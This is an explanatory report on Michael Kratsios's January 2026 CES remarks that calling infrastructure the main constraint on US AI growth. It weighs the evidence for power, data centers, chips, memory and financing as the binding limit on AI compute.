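# Infrastructure as the main constraint on US AI growth: Michael Kratsios at CES 2026

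## What Kratsios said at CES and the strategy behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that use electricity day and night. As models have grown and gained users, US officials and companies have argued about what limits further growth. Some point to chip supply, money or regulation, and others to data centers and power. On January 7, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, addressed the question at CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. According to one press account, he named infrastructure, which in this debate mostly means energy and data centers, as the main constraint on AI growth. He also set out the administration's strategy for winning what it calls the AI race, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure and global deployment.

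### The session and the people in it

The session ran from 11:30 to noon. *America's AI Future*, the official CES listing, names Kratsios and moderator Kinsey Fabrizio as the speakers. Fabrizio is president of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the trade group that runs CES. They spoke at the CES Foundry, a venue for AI and quantum computing at the Fontainebleau hotel.

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Senate confirmed him in March 2025. In Trump's first term he was US chief technology officer and, for a time, acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Between his two periods in government he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

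Kratsios's office, OSTP, has few direct powers. He described its work in the Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon* (2025), the transcript of a conference interview. OSTP is one of four White House policy offices, alongside those for economic, domestic and national security policy. Because the US has no department of science or of technology, many agencies share responsibility for the subject. OSTP's staff bring the relevant agencies together in a committee, settle conflicts between them and agree on a common position. For delivery drones, his example, the committee has to include the aviation regulator, because it oversees the airspace, and the Department of Homeland Security, because drones raise security questions.

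OSTP has the power to convene, but it issues no building permits, licenses no reactors and sets no electricity rates. It also has no authority over the county boards and state utility commissions that make many of the decisions about data centers. Kratsios can therefore influence infrastructure only indirectly, mostly by getting other federal agencies to act. John Hamre, who heads the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defended this arrangement when he introduced Kratsios in July 2025. According to CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Hamre argued that a technology as broad as AI cuts across every department, so only the president's own office can lead on it. He added that he would like to see a science department.

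Fabrizio was a friendly interviewer with interests of her own, as CTA represents more than 1,200 companies. When Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee a week after the session, Fabrizio and CTA's chief executive, Gary Shapiro, sent the members a statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). They praised the administration for backing the use of publicly available data to train AI, for giving priority to research, and for wanting to end the "patchwork" of differing state AI laws, and they asked Congress to put a national framework into law. They made no request about power or data centers, which suggests that the association's first concern was regulation. CTA disagrees with the administration on trade. According to *CES 2026* (2026), a report on the opening keynote by the trade magazine TWICE, Shapiro and Fabrizio attacked tariffs and trade restrictions to loud applause.

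CES, where Kratsios spoke, is best known for televisions and gadgets, but it drew more than 148,000 people in 2026, and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has worked to bring government there. CTA's *U.S. Government Speakers* lists 25 people for that week, including four senators, two governors and the chairs of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Shapiro told Axios in *Big Tech embraces Trump's AI agenda at CES* that the show wanted more policymakers to come and discuss AI and partnerships between government and business.

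Ruth Whittaker and Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way, who attended CES, noted in *Automation, Agents, Abundant Energy, and Accessories* (2026) that the show gives policymakers an early look at the problems new products will bring. They also watched the governors of Nevada and Alaska pitch their states as sites for data centers, partly by citing their energy supplies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told Bloomberg at the show that without Trump's energy policy "we would have a very hard time growing at all." Huang has a commercial interest in expanding the power supply, since data centers need power to run Nvidia's chips.

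### What he said, and how good the record is

CES put a video of the session online, and CTA cited it in its statement to the House. The written record consists of three press accounts, none of them a transcript. The fullest is by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and includes several direct quotations. Another is *CES2026* (2026), by the internet policy news service Broadband Breakfast. Washington AI Network's *U.S. Government Takes Center Stage at CES 2026* (2026) covers the session in a roundup of the week and quotes Kratsios once.

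The phrase "primary constraint" comes from Broadband Breakfast's summary line, where it appears without quotation marks, so it is the outlet's paraphrase and not a quotation from Kratsios. Washington AI Network offers some support, describing the urgent need to upgrade data centers and energy systems as a central theme of his remarks. However, its account does not rank infrastructure above other limits, and it is so similar to Broadband Breakfast's on innovation and state laws that it may not be independent evidence. MeriTalk did not report such a ranking either.

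The closest Kratsios comes to calling infrastructure "the main constraint" in a published transcript is at the CSIS event in July 2025, where he called "our ability to create the right amount of electricity," together with data centers, the "key ingredient" of the AI revolution. This is a weaker claim, because a key ingredient may be in ample supply, whereas the main constraint is the thing in short supply.

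According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said the administration had already cleared away federal obstacles to building energy infrastructure, and the biggest challenge was now "at the local level." He said communities needed to see some benefit from having a data center nearby. Washington AI Network reported that he also asked for faster permitting, since permits often delay projects. The two remarks are compatible but point to different remedies, because a president can order federal agencies to issue permits sooner but can't order a town to want a data center.

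Kratsios also said that anyone who wants to build a data center should be "building your own power to support that," rather than drawing on the larger grid and raising prices for other Americans. MeriTalk quotes him as introducing this with "the press has been very clear," which is probably a mishearing of "the president." MeriTalk also noted that the administration had at that point issued no public policy requiring companies to supply their own power. Two months later, at a White House event on electricity bills that Kratsios attended, Trump promised that data centers would be "creating their own electricity," according to the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). At CES, Kratsios also linked the need for power to nuclear energy, which he named as one of the administration's three technology priorities, along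 with AI and quantum technology.

On innovation, he argued for federal research and for fewer obstacles between an invention and the market. He complained that each state AI law adds compliance costs, which burden startups and small businesses most because they have no legal departments. He said he was working with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, on a national framework for Congress that would favor innovation and protect children. The administration delivered the framework in March. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios pressed lawmakers to act on it, and that its aims now include protection from higher utility bills.

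"Sometimes you have to take rules down," Kratsios said, but at other times the government has to write new ones so that a technology can reach the market. As an example, he said two people could build a superb self-driving car in a garage but could not sell it until the government approved it, so he wanted the necessary rules within two years.

The third heading, global deployment, meant getting other countries to adopt AI technology made in the US. Kratsios also spoke about workers, saying that AI literacy should start in kindergarten and continue through retraining programs that lead adults into AI-related jobs, according to Washington AI Network. The one remark it quotes from him fairly summarizes his outlook: "The future is already here. Our job is to make it deployable."

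### From the 2019 order to the AI Action Plan

According to Broadband Breakfast, Kratsios traced the strategy to a 2019 executive order and said it had since solidified into its three priorities. Trump signed that order, Executive Order 13859, on February 11, 2019, launching the American AI Initiative. CTA credits Kratsios as the initiative's architect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its summary covers research spending, workforce training, international collaboration and guidance for regulators, but not energy. Kratsios told the CSIS audience that the main focus in 2019 was leadership in research and development. Two of the three priorities he named at CES thus have clear precedents in the first Trump term, while infrastructure is largely a later addition.

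Kratsios's emphasis on infrastructure was also recent. In a Milken Institute interview in May 2025, he divided the strategy into "promote" and "protect." The first covered research, deregulation and adoption at home and abroad, and the second covered export controls, security in research labs, and keeping Chinese technology out of critical infrastructure. He mentioned electricity for AI only when the interviewer asked about nuclear energy and quantum science, saying that the country needed more power for the AI revolution and had stopped building reactors it knew how to build.

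By July the subject had a third of the national strategy to itself. On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Trump had ordered it in his first week back in office, and OSTP led the work, drawing on some 10,000 public comments. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for the January hearing, sets out its three pillars:

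- **Accelerate AI Innovation.** The administration wants to lift regulatory burdens, fund research, give scientists more data and computing capacity, and teach AI skills.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure.** Agencies are to speed up permits for data centers, adapt the electricity grid to AI's needs, support chip manufacturing at home and train people to build and run the facilities.
- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security.** The US is to sell its AI technology to friendly countries, tighten export controls on chips, resist Chinese influence in international bodies and test advanced models for dangers to national security.

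Trump issued three executive orders the same day. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" barred agencies from buying language models that don't meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" created a program to help companies sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" eased federal requirements for large data centers and the power facilities that serve them.

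The name of the third pillar has varied with the occasion. In the plan it was diplomacy and security; at CSIS a week later Kratsios called it exports, and at CES it was global deployment. The emphasis has shifted toward selling American technology and away from controlling what China may buy. The second pillar has changed less, though the matching priority in Kratsios's written testimony (2026) in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, a week after CES, was "securing energy dominance."

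That testimony helps in judging the CES remarks because the words are certainly his. He told the subcommittee that the administration's efforts to cut red tape and help AI construction had been "enormously successful." He said innovators would need regulatory clarity and certainty from Congress, and he did not call infrastructure the main constraint. This difference in emphasis proves little, since an official who wants a law passed will stress what lawmakers can supply. Still, if federal red tape is largely gone and infrastructure remains the main limit, most of what holds up construction must be something other than federal rules.

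### Data centers and the power system

An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers, which are computers stacked in cabinets called racks. It differs from an ordinary data center in its chips, which are graphics processors and similar designs that do huge numbers of calculations at once and need a great deal of power. One rack of Nvidia's recent AI systems draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 average American homes. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so cooling requires electricity too. Companies use the machines for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which the finished model answers its users. The computing capacity behind both is called compute.

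Engineers measure power in watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and would cover the average use of about 800,000 American homes. The largest AI data centers are now about this size. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and utilities bill for the total energy used in kilowatt-hours. A data center that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

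When a power plant generates electricity, a transformer next to the plant usually raises the voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, so that less energy is lost as heat on the way. Transmission lines then carry the power across the country. Near the customers, a substation lowers the voltage, and smaller local lines take the power to homes and shops. A very large data center often connects to the transmission network through its own substation instead of using the local lines.

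Several parties run this chain. The plant may belong to a utility or to an independent company that sells its output on a wholesale market. The utility owns the local lines and bills customers, or ratepayers, at rates that in most cases need approval from state regulators. The grid stores almost no electricity, so a grid operator, in much of the country a separate organization, balances supply and demand from second to second. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and the wholesale markets.

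Before a company can run a gigawatt of chips on grid power, the utility and the grid operator have to study whether the existing plants and lines can serve the new load, approve the connection, and arrange for whatever is missing to be built. This process is called interconnection. At CES, Kratsios urged an alternative, on-site generation, which means a power plant at the data center, with or without a link to the grid. MeriTalk gave two early examples: OpenAI and Oracle had begun building an off-grid gas plant in Texas, and Elon Musk's company xAI had used gas turbines to run its data centers in Tennessee.

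## What would make infrastructure the main constraint, rather than chips or money

An input is a binding constraint if having more of it would raise output now, while having more of any other input would not. For a company that wants more compute, the two physical inputs are chips and powered space, meaning a finished data center with a live electricity supply. Neither works without the other, so the compute that starts running in a given quarter equals whichever is smaller:

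*new compute = min(chips delivered, powered space added)*

Both space and chips can be measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt of space is a site that can draw a gigawatt, and a gigawatt of chips is as many chips as that site can run. The chips' own power ratings add up to roughly half of what the site draws, because the servers, networks and building use power too, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

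Suppose that each quarter chipmakers deliver enough chips for 1.0 GW, while builders finish 0.7 GW of powered space. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows change one input at a time.

| Chips delivered (GW) | Powered space added (GW) | Compute that starts running (GW) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | chips for 0.3 GW |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | chips for 0.8 GW |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | chips for 0.1 GW |
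| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | nothing |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | space for 0.3 GW |

If data center space stays at 0.7 GW, 50% more chips would add no working computing capacity. With the original number of chips, any added space would add an equal amount of working capacity until space reaches 1.0 GW. Beyond that, chips are the constraint, and new halls would be empty.

The table treats each quarter separately, but unused chips can be stored for later quarters. After a year at the rates in the first row, warehouses would hold enough chips for 1.2 GW of capacity. If builders then began finishing 1.3 GW a quarter, the stored chips would fill the extra space for another year, and chips would become the constraint only after that.

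The main constraint is the smallest input, which people often confuse with the slowest-growing one. A course website at Stanford University explains the weakest-link idea well, but then names energy as the current bottleneck because energy capacity grows 15 percent a year and chip production 45 percent. Identifying the bottleneck also requires the starting amounts. If there were space for 2.0 GW of chips but only 1.0 GW of chips to fill it, and both grew at those rates, chips would remain the constraint for about three years.

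Money is a third possible limit. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 0.7 GW in the example costs $35 billion a quarter. A company that could raise only $25 billion would build 0.5 GW and leave both chips and space unused. Unlike the physical inputs, money can buy more of the others, though often with a lag. Enough of it will produce a new chip factory, for example, but only after a few years.

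### Scarce, expensive or late

Several inputs can be scarce at once, meaning that buyers want more than they can get at the going price, but usually only one of them limits growth. Executives who complain about power in one interview and chips in the next may be right that both are scarce, and a company planning two years ahead has to pursue both.

An input can also be expensive without limiting how much a company builds. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that in July 2026 Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year by $20 billion, to about $220 billion, and blamed the price of memory and other components. Amazon did not slow its building, however. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* quotes chief executive Andy Jassy saying that the company was still on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027.

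For electricity, too, availability can matter more than price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center over twelve years. In the US version, doubling the price of electricity costs the owner $441 million, while opening a year late costs about $550 million. An owner would therefore pay more than double for power that came a year sooner, which is why data center companies talk much more about when they can get power than about what it costs.

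The same model helps distinguish a delay from a ceiling, a limit that no amount of waiting would lift. A late opening costs the owner $550 million, only about 5.5 percent of the data center's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, because most of the revenue is postponed rather than lost. A ceiling would cost the owner the whole $10 billion. Nearly everyone in the American debate is describing delays, since the country can build more power plants and lines.

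A delay can still be serious for an industry growing this fast. If additions to compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a constant one-year delay cuts them to 40 percent of what they would have been on any given date. Their growth rate falls only if the delay keeps getting longer.

### Four things "AI growth" could mean

In the press summary of his CES remarks, Kratsios names infrastructure as the main constraint on "AI growth" without specifying what is growing. The phrase could refer to growth in compute, revenue, capability or use, and these don't all have the same main constraint.

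Compute is the simplest case, and the formula above describes it.

Revenue depends on compute but can grow much faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion five months later, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Nobody's supply of chips or power grew fivefold in that time, but a company can earn more from each chip or take over chips that others were using. Revenue is more closely tied to compute at cloud companies, which rent out computers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company was short of capacity and that revenue "could be higher," CIO Dive reported. Revenue can also be limited by things other than chips or power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, missed revenue forecasts in the third quarter of 2026 even though its cloud revenue more than doubled, according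 to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Investors were concerned about slow growth in search, which more data centers would not obviously have fixed.

What the best AI models can do depends on research methods, the amount of compute, and who holds it. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of the most advanced models. One of those developers can therefore increase its compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share, until its share is so large that total production limits its growth. Until then, a national power shortage need not slow the leading model's progress.

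Use is the amount of work people and companies get AI to do. One measure is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens Nvidia's two main chip systems could produce if every unit sold by the end of 2025 ran the same large open model. Those units made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. The paper puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so capacity was ample for short requests but possibly not for the long tasks that AI agents carry out. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, although the demand figures are rough proxies.

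Long tasks also strain chips differently, because to write each new token a chip has to reread the model and the conversation so far from memory, and it often spends more time moving data than calculating. Faster memory therefore increases AI use without new power lines, even if the number of calculations a chip can perform stays the same. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

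Kratsios told Bloomberg at Davos that he thinks of winning the AI race as adoption. But his claim about infrastructure is easiest to defend for compute, and the evidence below is about compute.

### What a shortage of each input would look like

If power were the main constraint, chips would pile up because there was nowhere to plug them in. Companies would delay chip orders, chipmakers would have spare capacity, and sites with power would sell at a high price while uninstalled chips sold at a discount. If chips were the main constraint, finished data centers would lack chips, chip factories would run at full capacity, and chips would sell at a premium. If money were the main constraint, chips and powered sites would both be available, but companies would cancel projects they wanted to build.

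Much of the cited evidence fits more than one of these cases. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, were higher in spring 2026 than several years earlier, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is striking for an aging chip, and it shows that compute was scarce. But a rented H100 is already installed and powered, so its price would rise whichever input was short.

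Reports that data centers are full also don't show whether chips are sitting in warehouses. Jassy wrote in a shareholder letter that Amazon's cloud division added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025, was making money from it as fast as the company installed it, and still had demand it could not serve. This rules out weak demand as the constraint, but Amazon counts only installed capacity, which leaves out any chips in warehouses.

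Even an absence of idle chips would be only weak evidence that power is not the main constraint. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips, the most expensive part of a data center, usually arrive at the end of construction. CNAS adds that a company expecting to run short of power will not order chips it cannot run. A power shortage could therefore hold back the whole industry while few chips sat idle, because companies would simply order fewer of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to change if companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

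The direct test would be to subtract the number of AI chips running from the number delivered. Epoch AI has the closest data, but they are not precise enough. Its sales database counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Its separate survey of sites, which uses satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These data could easily miss a stockpile equal to a tenth of all AI chips.

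### Chips and memory in 2026

Without a direct count, the best evidence comes from chip factories, which were full in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, was running its production lines for 3-nanometer chips, a recent generation, at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that use rose to around 100 percent late that year, and at times went higher because TSMC put off maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, reportedly asked for more capacity and were turned down. If customers had lacked the power to run more chips, TSMC would have had spare capacity.

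On January 15, 2026, eight days after Kratsios spoke at CES, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors, "Still the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Wei said customers had asked him to solve the silicon problem first and not to worry about anything else. He had a reason to play down power, since investors might otherwise worry about TSMC's orders, but the company's full factories support his claim.

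Chip production is also limited by its scarcest input. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to it. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Packaging and memory must have limited output that year, because the designers could still have got more logic dies by outbidding phone makers.

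By spring 2026, CNAS judged that the packaging shortage was easing while logic had become one of the scarcest inputs. This is consistent with Epoch AI's 12 percent figure, because Epoch AI counted several generations of logic factory together, whereas the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, all need capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines.

Memory was also still short. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, and they had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each AI chip displaces a good deal of memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. In March 2026 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, named memory as the bottleneck and added, "It's been power in the past."

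That fits CNAS's account, in which power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and chip production took over in 2026. The Stack quoted Jassy in October 2025 as saying that for the industry "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might at some point move to chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again at that moment. CNAS has a stake in the conclusion because it uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. But its evidence comes mostly from companies with no stake in that argument, and some of them, such as Nvidia, want to sell there.

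The chip shortage also reflects how long factories take to build. CNAS estimates that a new one takes two to four years. In April 2026 TSMC expected supply to stay tight for about three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. By July it had raised its investment plans for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, S&P Global (2026) reported. That money could not produce many extra chips in 2026.

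AI computing capacity can keep growing under a binding constraint. On January 8, the day after the CES session, Epoch AI put the world's AI hardware at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips, needing over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. But Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

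Power needs have grown more slowly than these figures suggest, because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year for leading chips. If all chips sold improved at that rate, 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity would mean about 1.8-fold growth in the power each year's new chips need. To keep pace, builders would still have to add nearly twice as much powered space each year as the year before.

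### The case for power

Elon Musk made the opposite argument at Davos in January 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*, quotes him calling electrical power the limiting factor for AI and predicting that "maybe even later this year" companies would make more chips than they could turn on. In the formula's terms, he was predicting that the main constraint would shift from chips to power. His other remarks that winter point to chips as the constraint. CNAS's list of quotations includes his January 6 warning that his companies would "hit the chip wall" unless they built a factory, and on February 5 he said they would take as many chips as suppliers would give them.

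Musk's prediction had not clearly come true by late 2026. In its overview of AI chips, updated on November 18, Epoch AI still said that companies wanted more chips than they could get. It mentioned chips sitting in warehouses only as something that would happen if power ran short.

Power shortages do delay some places and companies. Rogelberg reports that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, may sit empty for years waiting for electricity. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025, when others had begun to worry about chips. Chittum reports that in October 2026 Hood said Microsoft's demand still exceeded supply and its quarterly spending had come in low because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion as a result. "Capacity" here most likely means rented data center space, perhaps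 with chips already in it. If so, one of the world's largest buyers had money it couldn't spend for lack of buildings or power.

These cases show that one company's constraint can differ from the industry's. A company with plenty of chips on order but a delayed building is short of space. If it gives up those chips, a rival with an empty data hall can use them, and the industry's total computing capacity hardly changes. Power constrains the whole industry only when powered space runs out everywhere the chips could go.

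CNAS notes that when executives call chips the tightest constraint, they are already counting on data centers abroad. If the US blocked chip exports to its allies, data center space with power might become the tightest constraint again. Kratsios's claim is therefore stronger for AI compute in the US than for American companies' compute, since those companies can send their chips wherever power is available. So far, most of the chips have stayed in the US. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72 percent.

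### Whether money is the limit

Epoch AI's August 2026 financing study examined how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion expansion. The case is a demanding test of whether money is the main constraint, because Anthropic announced the program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most young companies could not borrow several times their revenue for equipment that ages quickly.

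Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines, and Broadcom, which profits from their sale, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5 percent interest, against 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part. Some lenders were thus willing to take Anthropic's risk directly, but they charged more and committed much less. A similar arrangement, with Google as the guarantor, raised $15.2 billion to build five data center sites with 1.43 GW of capacity.

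Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. But the study covers one company during an unusually successful period, and its conclusion depends on Broadcom and Google being willing to back the debt. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion, which would be far harder for lenders to finance.

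The loans also help explain why power gets so much attention. They come to roughly $34 billion per gigawatt for chips and about $11 billion for sites. The comparison is rough because loans don't cover every cost, but a gigawatt of idle chips ties up about three times as much money as a gigawatt of idle building, so companies will pay heavily to have power ready before the chips arrive. Epoch AI has argued on similar grounds that expensive power is unlikely to stop them.

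By late 2026, the largest companies were spending their cash very quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell by 70 percent to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

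These companies' later actions are more informative than his assurance. Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast, and it did so because of the late capacity. All the 2027 guidance Fitzgerald collected pointed upward. The expense had become serious for these companies but was not yet limiting how much they built.

Smaller and more indebted companies have less room to spend. Oracle capped the amount it would raise for AI in October 2026, to the relief of its investors, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial gap among the big spenders, with some relying more on borrowing. The Information's account of a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda called capital the primary bottleneck. That may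 well be true for companies like these, which must borrow to buy chips that Amazon can pay for out of revenue.

AI developers also have to pay for compute before they know how much they will need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April because servers could not keep up with demand. Ordering too much compute would have hurt Anthropic's profits. A shortage can therefore result from caution in an earlier year, even if chips, sites and loans were all available then.

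### Kratsios's other statements that January

Kratsios addressed infrastructure at least twice more in January 2026. In written testimony to the House on January 14, he called the clearing of red tape "enormously successful." At Davos, an interviewer for Bloomberg's *Trump Adviser* asked him whether energy constraints were on the horizon or avoidable. He replied that the industry was finding a way to push through and that "we think we can meet that demand."

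The testimony fits Kratsios's remark at CES that the biggest remaining challenge was at the local level. It is harder to reconcile with his statement at Davos that the difficulty of getting permits was on everyone's mind. Perhaps he meant that much work remained despite the progress, although "enormously successful" doesn't suggest that.

Kratsios's remarks at CES and Davos conflict more directly. If infrastructure is the binding constraint, the country is not meeting companies' demand for power, and they would run more chips today if it did. At Davos, Kratsios said the country was meeting demand so far. "I think we're in a good place," he added, while agreeing that the US could always build more.

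He may have meant only the demand from customers already connected to the grid. A grid always supplies those customers, except in a blackout, and a data center still waiting for a connection doesn't appear in the figures for electricity use. In that sense the US could meet all its demand for power while a long line of projects waited. But the interviewer had asked about the growth people expect, and Kratsios answered that the government was "pacing it" and creating the right rules to meet "the ultimate demand."

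The two remarks are consistent if infrastructure is the biggest job ahead and would become the constraint if the country stopped building. This claim is weaker than the one in the press summary of CES, but close to what Kratsios said on the record in July 2025, when he called electricity and data centers the "key ingredient." It also fits better with what TSMC's customers were telling Wei in January 2026, that the chip shortage was the first problem to solve.

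## Why it takes years to get grid power to a data center

The long wait for power is the strongest argument for Kratsios's claim. Fortune (2026) reported that developers typically want a gigawatt within about two years. But US power projects that began operating in 2025 had taken a median of five years from their first request for a grid connection. TSMC expected chips to stay scarce for about three years from April 2026. If that forecast holds, a power plant whose owner applied for a connection that month would probably still be unfinished when the chip shortage ends, and power could then become the main constraint.

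### How much power data centers will need

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, revised its estimate of data center electricity demand in June 2026. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) estimates that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 4.7 percent of US electricity. It projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Data centers would then account for a third of the growth in US electricity use over those six years.

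The researchers estimate electricity use by multiplying the number of servers in operation by the average power each one draws, adding storage and network equipment, and scaling up the total for cooling. The result depends a lot on how heavily the AI chips are used. If the chips that answer users' requests are busier than expected and draw more power when idle, the 2030 estimate rises to 782 TWh. It falls to 590 TWh if AI chips last four years instead of five.

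The model takes forecast chip shipments as given and leaves out any shortage of grid power, so its 649 TWh is what the chips would use if companies could plug them all in. The forecasts already reflect limited chip production. If companies could get unlimited chips, they would want even more power.

Forecasters also disagree about current consumption. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025 and 728 TWh for 2030. Consumption would have had to nearly double in a year for both that 2025 figure and Berkeley Lab's 2024 figure to be right.

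Published numbers differ partly because they measure different things. A forecast of 649 TWh a year is an average draw of 74 GW. But data center operators request larger connections than they use, because they keep backup equipment and leave a margin. Smith and colleagues assume that operators use about half of what they request, so the same forecast implies 148 GW of grid connections.

Utilities forecast demand mostly from what customers tell them, and their totals run higher than market analysts' forecasts. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators had sent to federal regulators. These showed peak demand growing by 166 GW in five years, up from 24 GW in the forecasts made three years earlier. Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of that growth. Market analysts, some of whom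 work from chip shipments, expected data centers to add no more than about 65 GW, so Wilson and colleagues judged the utilities' figure to be roughly 25 GW too high.

Berkeley Lab's newer estimate supports the lower number. It implies that data centers' average draw will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. If they average 80 percent of their own peak, as the utility Duke Energy assumes for large new customers, their peak demand would rise by about 65 GW.

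Utilities overcount future demand partly because some requests are speculative or duplicates. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and others apply in several places for one project, according to *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. If a company asks three utilities for 1 GW each but builds only one 1 GW data center, the three forecasts together are 2 GW too high.

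In Texas, requests for grid power far exceed any plausible demand. Large users had requested 63 GW from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, by the end of 2024 and 226 GW by the following November, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) reported that the total had passed 438 GW by mid-2026, with nearly 90 percent of it from data centers. In August it reached an estimated 474 GW. Customers on that grid have never used more than 85.5 GW at one time. Texas alone had requests for about three times the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues expect all US data centers to need in 2030.

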